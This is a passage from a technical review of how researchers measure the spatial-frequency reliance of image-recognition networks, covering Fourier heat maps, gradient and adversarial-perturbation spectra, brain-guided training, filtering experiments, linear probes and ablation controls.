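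Removing frequencies can also make an image unlike the ones the network was trained on. Sharp training photographs contain fine detail that filtering can remove, and abrupt cutoffs add ripples beside edges. Some of the drop in performance may come from this unfamiliarity rather than from the missing information.

The heat-map method of Yin and colleagues leaves the photograph's own frequencies in place and adds one more. Let $U_{i,j}$ be a grating with a single frequency and orientation, scaled so that its squared pixel values add up to 1. The test image is

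$$\tilde x = x + s\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

where $s$ is +1 or −1 at random and $v$ sets the strength. The network classifies many such images, and its error rate fills the cell at position $(i,j)$ of a Fourier heat map. For ImageNet, $v$ was 15.7. If that is the strength in each of the three colours, the stripes in a 224-pixel image have an amplitude of about 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

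In these 2019 experiments, ordinary networks made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Training on noisy images made them more tolerant of high frequencies and less tolerant of the lowest. The ImageNet maps in the main paper stop at 31 cycles per image in each direction, so they do not cover the octave from 56 to 112.

A heat map can predict a network's other errors only if the network's response to single gratings predicts its response to patterns that contain many. This prediction failed when Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog, which is mostly low-frequency. The network became more tolerant of low-frequency gratings, but its accuracy on the foggiest images fell from 74 to 46 per cent. The noise and the fog had the same strength at each frequency on average, so the difference must lie in how their components combine, which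 tests with single gratings cannot measure.

### Gradients and adversarial perturbations

A network's input gradient lists how fast its loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is, would change with each pixel. Krishnamachari and colleagues proved that the Fourier transform of this gradient lists how fast the loss would change with each Fourier component. Write the image as $x=\mathcal F^{-1}x_f$, where $x_f$ holds its components. The chain rule multiplies the pixel gradient by the adjoint (the conjugate transpose) of $\mathcal F^{-1}$. With the factor $1/N$ in its definition, the transform is unitary, which means that this adjoint is $\mathcal F$ itself:

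$$\nabla_{x_f}L=\mathcal F(\nabla_x L)$$

The method needs only one backward pass through the network for each image. Krishnamachari and colleagues averaged the gradient over the three colours, took its Fourier transform and squared the size of each component. They then added up the components at each spatial frequency, divided by the total, and averaged over 1,000 images to get each frequency's share of the network's sensitivity. Averaging over colours first can hide some of this sensitivity, because if a network compares red with green, its gradients for the two colours have opposite signs and cancel.

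Ordinary ImageNet networks were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, with peak sensitivity at middle frequencies. Networks trained on CIFAR10 were most sensitive to high frequencies, while those trained on photographs of house numbers were most sensitive to low frequencies. Adversarial training moved the peak to low frequencies on all three datasets.

The last measure uses an adversarial attack. Projected gradient descent, a common method, starts with faint random noise, repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, and trims any change that exceeds a fixed limit. The experimenter keeps the perturbations that cause an error and calculates how their power is divided among frequencies. This assumes that a perturbation of limited size will have most of its power at the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive.

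Perturbation spectra depend on gradient spectra because the attack follows the gradient, and Krishnamachari and colleagues found that the two closely resemble each other. Yin and colleagues warned in 2019 that the perturbation spectrum also depends on how the attacker builds the perturbation. The usual attack, for example, takes only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, which turns a sine grating into a square wave and moves 19 per cent of its power into harmonics. Yin and colleagues also pointed out that removing high frequencies would not protect a network whose perturbations are mostly high-frequency, since an attacker could search the low frequencies instead.

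### Why the measures disagree

Removing frequencies and reading gradients can give different results even for a linear network. Suppose a category's score is a weighted sum of component amplitudes, and the components at 7 and 56 cycles per image both have a weight of 1. Amplitudes in photographs are roughly proportional to $1/f$, so let the two amplitudes be 8 and 1.

| Component (cycles per image) | Amplitude in the photograph | Loss of score when removed | Change when noise adds 2 | Gradient |
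|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 56 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The coarse component is eight times as important as the fine one when measured by removal, but the two are equally important when measured by added noise or by gradient. An attack with limited energy would also divide that energy equally between them. The results differ because removal depends on how much of each frequency the photograph contains, while the other measures apply the same change at both frequencies.

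Removing a band and reading its gradient can also give different results when the network is nonlinear, because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to one image, while removing a band is a large change. If the coarse component's contribution stops growing once its amplitude passes 1, the gradient at an amplitude of 8 is zero, but removing the component still lowers the score by 1.

Adding up power over all orientations also favours high frequencies, because the number of components grows with frequency. White noise has equal power in every component, yet three quarters of its power below 112 cycles per image is in the octave from 56 to 112, and only about 0.1 per cent is below 3.5. A spectrum that rises towards high frequencies is therefore weak evidence that a network prefers fine detail, and it is safer to compare two networks measured in the same way.

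The choice of measure may change which architecture seems to depend more on fine detail. In the gradient spectra, a vision transformer was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, while the sensitivity of ResNet18 and two other networks tapered off at high frequencies. The filtering and noise experiments of Bai and colleagues and of Park and Kim suggested the opposite. The networks and their training also differed between studies, so the choice of measure may not explain the disagreement.

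### Networks guided by brain data

Networks become more robust to adversarial attacks when training pushes their internal activity towards that of the human visual cortex. One proposed explanation is that this training makes them rely on lower frequencies. Shao and colleagues tested this explanation with perturbation spectra in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (May 2026).

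The experiment began with eleven ResNet-18s that classify 50 ImageNet categories. Seven were also trained to make the layer before the output resemble brain-scanner recordings, with a different visual area for each network. The four controls were an ordinary baseline, a network matched to random signals and two matched to recordings of brain responses to the wrong images. The networks guided by late areas of the ventral stream were the most robust.

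The researchers then measured how each network's share of perturbation power in each band differed from the baseline's, and correlated this difference with the gain in robustness. Four bands stood out:

| Band (cycles per image) | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

The correlation was highest in the 28–56 band, where Subramanian and colleagues had placed the human recognition channel in 2023. It was negative at 7–14, so robustness did not simply increase as reliance moved towards lower frequencies. Other attack strengths and two other kinds of attack gave nearly the same profiles.

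These correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests. The shares in each network add up to 100 per cent, so a smaller share at 56–112 means a larger share elsewhere. Also, only ten networks were compared with the baseline, and they lay roughly along one scale, from useless guidance to guidance by late visual areas. Any property that changes steadily along that scale will correlate with robustness, whether or not it makes networks robust.

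### Training towards a band

Shao and colleagues therefore trained new networks to rely on chosen bands. They altered some of the training images by scrambling the phases of all the other frequencies. If a component has amplitude $A$ and phase $\phi$, and $\phi_r$ is a random phase, the new phase is

$$\phi'=\arg\left(M e^{i\phi}+(1-M)e^{i\phi_r}\right)$$

The mask $M$ is 1 at frequencies that keep their original phase, 0 at those that get the random phase, and between 0 and 1 at the edges of the band. Converting $Ae^{i\phi'}$ back into pixels gives an image with the same amount of every frequency as the original, but with recognisable structure only in the chosen band. The researchers did this to 30 or 50 per cent of the training images, trained five networks from scratch in each condition, and tested them on intact photographs.

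Training towards 28–56 cycles per image increased reliance on that band, as intended, but made the networks less robust than the baseline. Scrambling half the images reduced robustness more than scrambling 30 per cent of them. Networks trained towards both this band and frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image were also less robust than the baseline, although their reliance profile was closer to that of the brain-guided networks.

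Training towards low frequencies alone may have improved robustness slightly, but the paper's descriptions of the outcome differ. The results section describes these networks as comparable to the baseline or slightly more robust, while the methods section describes all the frequency-trained networks as comparable or worse.

Reliance on low frequencies probably does not explain most of the brain-guided networks' advantage. The researchers also trained two low-frequency networks with a recipe as close as possible to the brain-guided one, and these networks' reliance on low frequencies rose about two to four times as much as the guided networks' had. One was still no more robust than any guided network. The other only matched the network guided by the lateral occipital area, and that network's reliance on low frequencies had barely changed.

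Training against a band gave a similar result. Scrambling only 28–56 cycles made the networks less robust, but scrambling only the frequencies below 3.5 did more harm. None of the frequency-trained networks matched activity in V1 or V4, an intermediate visual area, nearly as well as the brain-guided ones did. Shao and colleagues conclude that changes in frequency reliance are probably a by-product of learning more brain-like representations.

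The experiment's implications for human vision are limited because the location of the human band is uncertain. The 2026 refit of the masking data put the band's centre below the band that Shao and colleagues trained towards. The printed formula for the mask also leaves some doubt about which band the training used. It centres the mask where $\log_2 f=4.5$, which is 22.6 cycles per image if $f$ is in cycles per image. But the 4.5 comes from the 2023 study, where it meant 4.5 octaves above 1.75 cycles, or about 39.6 cycles. Reliance increased at 28–56 cycles per image, which suggests that the training used the intended band and only the formula is wrong.

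### Why filtering shifted reliance less precisely

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with filtered images, removing the other bands instead of scrambling them. The filter for 28–56 cycles shifted reliance only slightly. The filter for frequencies below 3.5 cycles most increased reliance on octaves outside its target, and no filtered condition improved robustness.

They suggest that filtering removes the other bands from an image without reducing the network's reliance on them. A linear network shows how this could happen. During training, each weight's update is proportional to its input. If a filter has removed the fine detail, that input is zero and the weight on fine detail does not change. The intact images in the training set still reinforce that weight. In a scrambled image, the fine detail is present but randomly arranged, so a network that relies on it makes errors, and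 training reduces the weight.

Scrambling still leaves one cue in the other bands, because it preserves their amplitudes. If one category tends to have more fine texture than another, a network could learn to use that difference without information about where the texture is.

### Blurring images at test time

Filtering an image just before a network sees it, with no retraining, can make the network's errors more human. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, tested this in February 2026 with 17 sets of altered images in 16 categories, which people had seen for 200 milliseconds each. They measured error consistency, which compares how often two observers are right or wrong on the same images with how often this would happen by chance:

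$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{observed}}-p_{\text{chance}}}{1-p_{\text{chance}}}$$

Most of their experiments used OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large vision transformer trained to match images with captions. They compared it with Imagen, an image generator that other researchers had used as a classifier.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
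| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, reduced to 64 pixels and enlarged | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, Gaussian blur of 2.5 pixels | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

Imagen reduces its input to 64 pixels, which may explain its human-like errors. Earlier work suggested that these errors came from its training to generate images, but reducing OpenCLIP's input to the same size gave it a higher error consistency than Imagen's. Blur also helped nearly all the other networks tested. A standard ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 0.80 with a blur of 3 pixels.

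The learned filter could pass any combination of frequencies, and it also turned out to be low-pass. Its score is probably somewhat inflated, because Wolff and colleagues fitted its 12,544 values to fewer than 12,000 images and tested it on the same images.

Blur may have improved OpenCLIP's error consistency partly by lowering its accuracy to the human level, since two observers with very different accuracies cannot have the highest possible error consistency. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Imagen's accuracy was also close to the human level and its error consistency was only 0.31.

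Wolff and colleagues propose that the best blur imitates the limits of human contrast sensitivity during a brief presentation. Filtering the images with a measured human sensitivity curve gave an error consistency of 0.365, almost the same as the best blur. The best blur, 2.5 pixels, halves the amplitude at 17 cycles per image and leaves 15 per cent at 28, so the network's errors were most human when the images had lost most of the 28–56 band. This result agrees better with the refitted human channel than with the original one, although viewing time and image size also affect which frequencies people use.

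### Filtering tests on vision-language models

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) applied similar tests to Qwen3-VL-2B, a two-billion-parameter vision-language model, using 400 multiple-choice questions about images. Low-frequency, high-frequency and full-spectrum noise each changed about half of the answers. Attacks limited to 8/255 per pixel succeeded 79 per cent of the time when confined to low frequencies, 82 per cent when confined to high frequencies and 81 per cent with no frequency restriction.

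These results count against the idea that only low frequencies matter to the model. They are less informative about which band matters more, because attacks this strong succeed almost equally well in every band. The effect of noise is also surprisingly large, given that rotating the image changed only 12 per cent of the answers and shifting it 6 per cent in the main experiments on the same model and benchmark. Running images through the filtering procedure without adding noise would show how many of the changes come from the procedure itself.

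Wani and colleagues also removed progressively more of each image, keeping either the frequencies below a cutoff or those above it. In both cases, the gap in score between the chosen answer and its nearest rival shrank gradually, often long before the answer changed. For each image, they recorded the smallest cutoff at which the answer changed, and they interpret small values in the low-pass test as sensitivity to the loss of fine detail. But a small cutoff in that test removes all but the lowest frequencies, so an answer that changes only at a small cutoff has stayed the same despite the loss of most of the fine detail.

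They conclude that the model depends on how low and high frequencies align. But their tests show only that it is sensitive to both, which would also be true if it processed the two separately and added the results.

### Frequency shortcuts

The experimenter chooses the bands in these experiments, and a network may rely on a set of frequencies that matches none of them. A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that is enough for a network to recognise a class but can also make it mistake other images for that class.

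Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) looked for such sets in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* They removed one Fourier component at a time from the images of a class and recorded how much the network's loss increased. They ranked the components by this increase and kept the top 5 per cent, which would be about 2,500 of the 50,176 components in a 224 × 224-pixel image. They then filtered every test image, whatever its class, to leave only those components. A class has a shortcut if the network still recognises its filtered images and also assigns many filtered images of other classes to it.

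Networks trained on a ten-class subset of ImageNet recognised filtered images of a container ship and a Siamese cat. When images of other classes were reduced to the same frequency components, predictions shifted towards those two classes. Unusual images might push a network's predictions towards the same class whatever frequencies they contain, so random sets of 5 per cent of the components are a useful comparison.

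Wang and colleagues also built four datasets of artificial 32-pixel images, each with four classes, to control which frequencies were informative. In each dataset, one class contained frequencies from a single band, and ResNet18 always learned that class first, even when its band was the highest. Another class contained all four bands. In two of the datasets, removing two of those bands changed the network's accuracy on this class by only one percentage point, so it had learned to classify these images without them even though they were available throughout training.

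Natural photographs offer similar cues. Zebra images had more power at middle and high frequencies than images from the other nine classes, and early in training the network's zebra predictions were more precise than its predictions for most other classes. Phase scrambling would preserve this difference in power.

Ranking frequency components one at a time can miss shortcuts with redundant components. If either of two components is enough to identify a class, removing one has no effect because the other remains, so both rank low. The selected components can also include both low and high frequencies. A shortcut of this kind is a pattern in the network's answers and may not correspond to any unit tuned to one band.

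### Identical reliance from different units

Like masking, these measures depend only on how a network's output changes with its input, so they cannot show which units produced the result.

Removing frequencies and reading gradients cannot show whether a network has separate units for coarse and fine detail. Suppose one network sends an image straight to a classifier. Another splits the image into low-pass and high-pass versions with the kernels [1, 2, 1]/4 and [−1, 2, −1]/4, whose outputs add up to the original image, and sends their sum to the same classifier. The classifier receives the same pixels in both cases, so removing a band, adding a grating, taking the gradient or running the same attack gives identical results for the two networks. Only the second has such units, and an experimenter would have to record from them or alter them to find out.

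## Probing and ablating frequency-tuned units

Researchers use linear probes and ablations to look inside a network. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on a frozen network's recorded activity, to test what can be predicted about the image from a layer's activity. In an ablation, researchers remove or replace part of the activity while the network runs and measure how its output changes.

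A successful probe shows that a weighted sum of the layer's activity can recover the information, but not that the rest of the network uses it. Like a tuning curve, a probe can identify a unit that later layers don't use.

A probe can also miss information that the layer contains. Take two linear units whose preferred phases are a quarter of a cycle apart. Their responses to a grating are $A\cos\phi$ and $A\sin\phi$, where $A$ is the amplitude and $\phi$ the phase. Together they determine the amplitude exactly, because

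$$(A\cos\phi)^2+(A\sin\phi)^2=A^2$$

But if the phase varies at random, each response is equally likely to be positive or negative at any amplitude, so no weighted sum of the two responses correlates with $A$. A linear probe therefore fails on these responses, but it can recover $A^2$ perfectly from a later layer that squares and sums them. A probe can thus do better at a later layer because the format has changed, even if that layer contains no more information.

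### Frequency content through three transformers

In June 2026, *Beyond Compression* used probes to track frequency content through three vision transformers: two versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. The study converted 10,000 photographs from ImageNet and 10,000 from COCO to greyscale and divided each image's frequency spectrum into 12 bands of about 0.6 octaves. For each band, it trained a regression, with a penalty on large weights, to predict the band's share of an image's total energy from the activity of one layer. The regression was trained on 8,000 images and tested on the other 2,000. The study calls the correlation between predicted and true shares the band's accessibility.

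Each image had one vector per layer. At the patch embedding, this vector was the average over all patches. For CLIP's later stages, it was the class token, an extra token that gathers information about the whole image. For DINOv2, it was the patch average at the middle and last layers and the class token at the output. The table gives the mean accessibility over the 12 bands for ImageNet.

| Model | Patch embedding | Middle layer | Last layer | Output |
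|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.331 | 0.714 | 0.520 | 0.518 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.260 | 0.761 | 0.568 | 0.562 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 0.375 | 0.754 | 0.595 | 0.508 |

Accessibility peaked at the middle layer in every band, although according to the paper's introduction the largest losses occur there. At the patch embedding, the lowest band had a correlation of 0.4 to 0.6, the next band was 0.25 to 0.30 lower, and the highest band had a correlation of 0.15 to 0.35. Accessibility declined broadly across bands from the middle layer to the last. In CLIP the decline was steepest around the second band, roughly 1.5 to 2.3 cycles per image, while in DINOv2 it was more even.

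The output of CLIP has fewer dimensions than its last layer (768 instead of 1,024 in the larger model), which could by itself make frequencies harder to read. The study therefore replaced the learned projection with 20 random projections of the same size. Write $\alpha_k$ for the accessibility of band $k$. The residual spectral loss is

$$\mathrm{RSL}_k=\frac{\alpha_k(\text{last})-\alpha_k(\text{output})}{\alpha_k(\text{last})}-\text{the average of the same ratio for random projections}$$

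For CLIP, it stayed within about ±0.035 in every band, so the learned projection made frequencies no harder to read than a random one did.

For DINOv2, the loss ran from about 0.22 at low and middle frequencies to 0.10 at the highest. It has a different meaning here, because DINOv2's output has as many dimensions as its last layer and the control was a random rotation. Rotating the activity changes neither the information in it nor the fit of a regression with this penalty, so subtracting the control does not change the loss. The loss also compares the average over patches with the class token, which the network does not compute from that average. It therefore shows that frequencies can be read less accurately from the class token, but not that a pooling step removed them.

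The low values at the patch embedding need not mean that the embedding loses frequencies either. The study attributes them to the small area that each patch covers, but a linear probe can hardly recover energy from the embedding anyway, because the embedding is linear and energy is a squared quantity. Swapping light and dark reverses the sign of a linear response but leaves every band's energy unchanged. Averaging over patches also cancels every grating that does not repeat exactly from one patch to the next. The full set of embedded patches contains all the image information available to later layers, so the rise towards the middle layer must come from how that information is encoded and how the patches are summarised.

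As printed, the calculation also mixes brightness into the frequency bands. It multiplies each picture by a smooth window that fades it towards the edges, and only then removes the zero frequency. The window gives even a uniform grey picture components of one cycle per image in each direction, which all fall in the lowest band. For a picture with a mean brightness of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, these components would contain more energy than all the picture's contrast. Since each of the 12 targets is a share of the total, brightness would affect them all. Brightness might also explain why the lowest band stands out at the patch embedding, where brightness is easy to read. Subtracting the mean before applying the window would avoid the problem.

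Even with a perfect measure of energy, a probe could predict a picture's spectrum in a layer with no frequency-tuned units. Grass has more fine texture than sky, so the probe could rely on units that represent the picture's subject. Filtering the same photographs in different ways would vary the frequencies while keeping the subject fixed. The study describes its analysis as observational and claims no causal effects.

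### Contrast sensitivity by probe

Probes can also measure a layer's sensitivity to faint gratings. In *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023) gave 240 pretrained networks the kind of test used on human observers. They trained a linear classifier on each network's frozen features to pick which of two photographs had the higher contrast. They then tested it on pairs of images in which only one contained a grating, varying the grating's frequency and orientation. The classifier had never trained on gratings, so it could not simply have learned to detect them.

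As in people, sensitivity was highest at intermediate frequencies for patterns of light and dark, and at low frequencies for colour patterns. All the architectures showed these human-like curves, some at early layers and others at middle or final ones. Networks trained on low-level tasks such as removing noise matched the human curve best, though networks trained to recognise objects also showed a human-like curve.

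As with the human curve, a single broad filter could produce the same overall shape, so the result does not show whether the layers contain separate channels. The classifier also affects the shape, because it learns its weights from photographs. If it gives little weight to the units that respond to fine gratings, measured sensitivity to fine gratings will be low even if those units respond strongly.

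An earlier study, *Human perception in computer vision* (2017), measured responses to gratings without a trained classifier. It compared a network's activity for a grating with its activity for a plain grey image and averaged the absolute differences over units. Low-contrast gratings produced the largest change at intermediate frequencies, so a preference for these frequencies can appear without a probe. At high contrast, the change in the final layers was nearly the same at every frequency. This resembles human perception, in which strong gratings of different frequencies appear to have about the same contrast. Because the measure averages over all the units in a layer, it does not show how any one of them is tuned.

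Akbarinia and colleagues conclude that efficient processing of the natural world drives the shape of the contrast sensitivity curve. *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders* (2021) tested autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild an image from an internal code. The deeper ones did the task better but matched human contrast sensitivity less well, which is a reason for caution about that conclusion. If doing the task well were enough to produce the human curve, the better networks should have matched it more closely, so the architecture must matter too, at least for these networks.

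### An ablation experiment for a frequency channel

To learn whether the network uses a group of tuned units, an experimenter has to change their activity. Selectivity is a poor guide to the outcome. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that removing units selective for objects improved classification. A test for frequency channels could run as follows:

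1. Choose the units in one layer that have band-pass tuning curves with a peak in the band of interest.
2. Replace the activity of these units at every position, and leave the rest of the layer alone.
3. Measure accuracy on ordinary photographs and on photographs filtered to a single band. None of these should have played a part in choosing the units.
4. Repeat the experiment with many random sets of units from the same layer, matched to the chosen set in number and activity.
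5. Repeat all of this with units tuned to a different band.

If ablating the units lowered accuracy only in their own frequency band, that would support a frequency channel. The table gives an invented example, with drops in accuracy in percentage points.

| Units removed | Images with only 7–14 cycles | Images with only 28–56 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to 7–14 cycles | 30 | 3 |
| Tuned to 28–56 cycles | 4 | 25 |
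| Random, matched | 4 | 5 |

This comparison requires ablating both groups of tuned units. If only the units tuned to fine detail were removed, a larger drop in accuracy on the fine-detail images could mean that the network recognises those images less securely, so that any disturbance would reduce accuracy on them more. The opposite problem arises when accuracy on filtered images is already close to chance, because an ablation can then lower it very little. The ordinary CIFAR10 network that Krishnamachari and colleagues tested on low-pass images would be unsuitable for this reason. Measuring the network's score for the correct category helps, since that score can fall even when the network's answer stays the same.

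Another test, modelled on Blakemore and Campbell's adaptation experiment, measures contrast sensitivity after ablation, using a fixed probe at a later layer. If units tuned to 28 cycles per image form a frequency channel, removing them should leave a notch in the probe's sensitivity around that frequency. If sensitivity falls at all frequencies, the units do not form a channel, even if each is sharply tuned to gratings.

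The effect of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces the units' activity. Suppose a unit's activity has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 across images. The root-mean-square change is $\sqrt{3^2+1^2}$, or about 3.2, if the activity is set to zero, 1 if it is set to its mean, and $\sqrt2$, or about 1.4, if it is replaced with the value from a randomly chosen other image. Zero may be a value that later layers hardly ever receive. The mean is closer to normal activity, but using it removes all variation across images. A resampled value is realistic but adds information about the wrong image.

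A more specific ablation for frequency channels is to filter the band out of a photograph, record the tuned units' activity, and insert that activity while the network processes the intact photograph. If accuracy then falls about as much as it does when the network processes the filtered photograph, most of the band's effect on accuracy passes through those units.

### Controls for selection, size and position

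An experimenter who chooses units and tests them on the same images will overestimate their effect. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (Ranka and Chopra, 2026) demonstrates this with units chosen for a property other than frequency tuning. Ranka and Chopra searched an image-generating network for feature maps that respond differently to two regions of the same colour that people see as different. Setting 140 such maps to zero reduced the illusion signal at a later layer by 43.8 per cent, compared with an average of 4.7 per cent for 500 random sets of 140 maps. But there were only 35 images, and when Ranka and Chopra chose the maps without using the test image, the median reduction fell to 21.8 per cent.

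In the same experiment, removing the selective maps from that later layer disturbed the final picture less than removing random maps did. The selective maps affected activity inside the network but contributed little to its output. The same could be true of frequency-tuned units, so a change in the next layer's activity after removing them is not enough to show that the network's answers depend on their frequency band.

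A random control set with as many units as the ablated set may still differ from it in activity. Since photographs are strongest at low frequencies, removing units tuned to those frequencies may cause a larger change than removing random units. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, developed a stricter control for whole blocks of a network. They replaced one block's output with its mean and recorded the resulting perturbation. In the control, they added this perturbation at the same place but shuffled its values among the units, which preserved its size but not its match to what the block had computed.

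The test used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In MambaVision-T, a network that combines attention with layers that scan the patches in sequence, removing a single block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled perturbations lowered it by almost the same amount. Perturbations of similar relative size lowered accuracy by 0.08 points at one block and 0.58 at another, so much of the damage depended on where the perturbation was applied. Without the shuffled control, the second block would have seemed far more important than the first.

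The shuffled control can detect damage that depends on content. In DeiT-Small, a standard vision transformer, the real ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled one. But in the first layer, the shuffled perturbation caused a drop of 10.1 points and the real ablation a drop of only 1.4. Shuffling can move large values into units that normally vary little, which may be especially harmful. Kousar and Zia therefore used a second control that keeps every unit's magnitude but reverses the sign of about half the units. A study of tuned units could use both controls and draw its random sets from units with variance similar to that of the tuned ones.

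Removing one unit at a time can also hide what a group does. In MambaVision-T, removing all six attention blocks together lowered performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the drops from removing each block separately. Shuffled perturbations that kept the alignment between blocks lowered it by 7.8 points. If several units respond to the same band, each may appear unnecessary because the others can replace it, so the experimenter should also remove them as a group. Whether the effects of removing two different bands add up is a separate question that concerns independence.

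### Refitting the probe after an ablation

Some experiments remove a direction found by a probe, rather than removing a chosen set of units. A direction is a weighted combination of units, and removing it means subtracting the part of the layer's activity that lies along it. Researchers often conclude that the network needed the information if accuracy falls, and that it did not if accuracy holds.

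Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, showed that neither conclusion follows, because the information usually remains. The experiments used networks that process sequences, on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets nest. In one bracket-tracking transformer, a probe decoded the depth with 1.000 accuracy. After Jiang removed the probe's direction, a newly trained probe on the same layer again scored 1.000, although the network had lost nearly a third of its task accuracy.

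If two units in a layer both encode the energy at 28 cycles per image, a probe may use only the first. Removing that unit breaks the probe, but a new probe can use the second unit. A large drop in the network's performance may therefore mean only that its later layers relied on the removed unit, and no drop may mean that they relied on the other.

Jiang removed directions repeatedly instead of once, fitting a new probe after each removal until no linear probe did better than chance. He compared the result with removing random subspaces (sets of directions) of the same dimension. In two pretrained models, erasing the target removed 71 and 89 per cent of the accuracy, while random erasure removed less than 3 per cent. Most of the task performance therefore depended on representations that had seemed unimportant after a single removal. Probes read the target best several blocks after the layer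 where ablation did the most harm, so probe accuracy alone cannot determine where to ablate.

Jiang's method removes only what a linear probe can find, which is a serious limit for spatial frequency. In the layer with responses $A\cos\phi$ and $A\sin\phi$, a linear probe for amplitude performs at chance, so the procedure would stop without removing anything, even though the layer fully encodes amplitude. An experimenter could instead probe for the two signed components of each grating, or add squared activity to the probe's inputs.

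Repeating a test of frequency reliance after the ablation can also reveal other routes by which a band reaches the output. If the removed activity was the band's only route, filtering that band out of the image should not lower performance any further.

### Ablations of frequency bands and filters

*Object recognition in primates* (2024) removed whole frequency channels from a model made of V1-like filters in four frequency channels, followed by a trained classifier. Removing two channels had little effect unless they were the two tuned to the highest frequencies. The lowest frequencies did not play a major role, although they might seem important for the overall shape of a face.

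This could mean that the classifier needs fine detail. But the study notes a confound: the model has more filters at higher frequencies, so removing the top two of its four channels removes more than half of all the filters. Removing random sets of the same sizes, drawn from all four channels, would show how much of the damage comes just from the number of filters removed. The test images also contained all frequencies, so the experiment could not show whether the damage was confined to the missing band.

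The study also trained the classifier 100 times to group the filters by their usefulness to it. Only 406 filters had a weight of the same sign in every run, and they made up 2, 9, 10 and 5 per cent of the filters in the four channels. Because the most consistently used filters were a small minority in every channel, a whole channel may be a poor description of what the classifier depends on, even in a model built from channels.

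VOneResNet-50, the network with a fixed front end of V1-like Gabor filters, allows the same kind of experiment in a deep network because its designers set the frequency of each filter. Removing filters from the trained network tests whether the later layers depend on them. If researchers instead remove the filters before training, the later layers can learn to use the remaining bands. A small drop in performance would then show that the removed band is replaceable, but the original network could still rely on it heavily.

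People built the tuned filters in both models. Ablating learned filters would test the stronger claim that training itself produced a functional channel. Abraham, Hauenstein and Scheirer (2025), in *Wavelet-Based Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision Transformers via Frequency-Aware Ablations*, studied a trained transformer but removed wavelet subbands rather than tuned units. A wavelet transform splits a signal into coarse and fine parts while keeping track of where each part occurs. They report, as a preliminary finding on the small images of CIFAR-10, that high-frequency details may influence how faithfully the image can be reconstructed and how attention is distributed.

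The wavelets limit what such a result can show about a frequency band. The Haar wavelet, which Abraham and colleagues single out, splits each pair of neighbouring pixels into their average and half their difference. At a frequency of $f$ cycles per pixel, the average has a gain of $\cos\pi f$, the same as two-pixel average pooling, and the difference has a gain of $\sin\pi f$. Both pass 71 per cent of the amplitude at 0.25 cycles per pixel, and the difference, the "fine" part, still passes 38 per cent at 0.125. Removing the difference therefore weakens a wide range of frequencies, and the effect on the network does not reveal which units process them.

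### Units and directions

In an ablation of learned tuning, the experimenter also has to decide whether to remove units or directions. Take again two units that contain a coarse signal $u$ (14 cycles per image) and a fine signal $v$ (56 cycles) in mixed form:

$$a=\frac{u+v}{\sqrt2}\qquad\qquad b=\frac{u-v}{\sqrt2}$$

A later layer can recover the coarse signal as $(a+b)/\sqrt2=u$. If an experimenter sets $a$ to zero, this sum becomes $(u-v)/2$, which halves the coarse signal and lets fine gratings produce a false one. Because the ablation affects both bands, the layer containing $a$ and $b$ seems not to separate them. Subtracting the component along the direction in which $a$ and $b$ increase equally removes the coarse signal $u$ and leaves the fine signal $v$ unchanged.

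Ablating directions works better in a transformer's residual stream, where such mixing is arbitrary. In a convolutional network, a rectifier usually acts on each unit separately. If it acts on $a$ and $b$, it sets $a$ to zero whenever $u+v$ is negative, so whether one band passes through $a$ depends on the other. The mixture is then part of the computation, and an ablation after the rectifier should remove units rather than directions.

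A probe's direction may also differ from the direction in which the frequency signal changes the layer. For example, one unit might contain a band's signal $s$ plus an unrelated signal $n$, while a second unit contains only $n$. The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first to obtain $s$. If the experimenter removes that probe direction, both units become $n+s/2$, so the second unit now responds to the band when it did not before. To avoid this, the experimenter can compare the layer's activity with and without the band in the image and remove the direction in which it changes, which in this example is the first unit alone.

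Sparse autoencoders, which Mohan and colleagues used to look for orientation tuning, provide candidate directions without a frequency label. Each feature adds a fixed pattern to the reconstruction, scaled by the feature's activation. An experimenter can measure the features' tuning with gratings and then subtract one feature's contribution from the layer's original activity. Replacing all of the layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction would be a mistake, because reconstruction errors would add to the effect of the ablation.

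Autoencoder features need the same controls as units. Several features may respond to the same band, so removing one can leave the information available in the others. A second autoencoder trained on the same layer from a different random start may also learn different features. If ablation impairs performance in only one band with the first autoencoder but in all bands with the second, the apparent channel may come from the autoencoder rather than the network.

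## Testing whether frequency bands are processed independently

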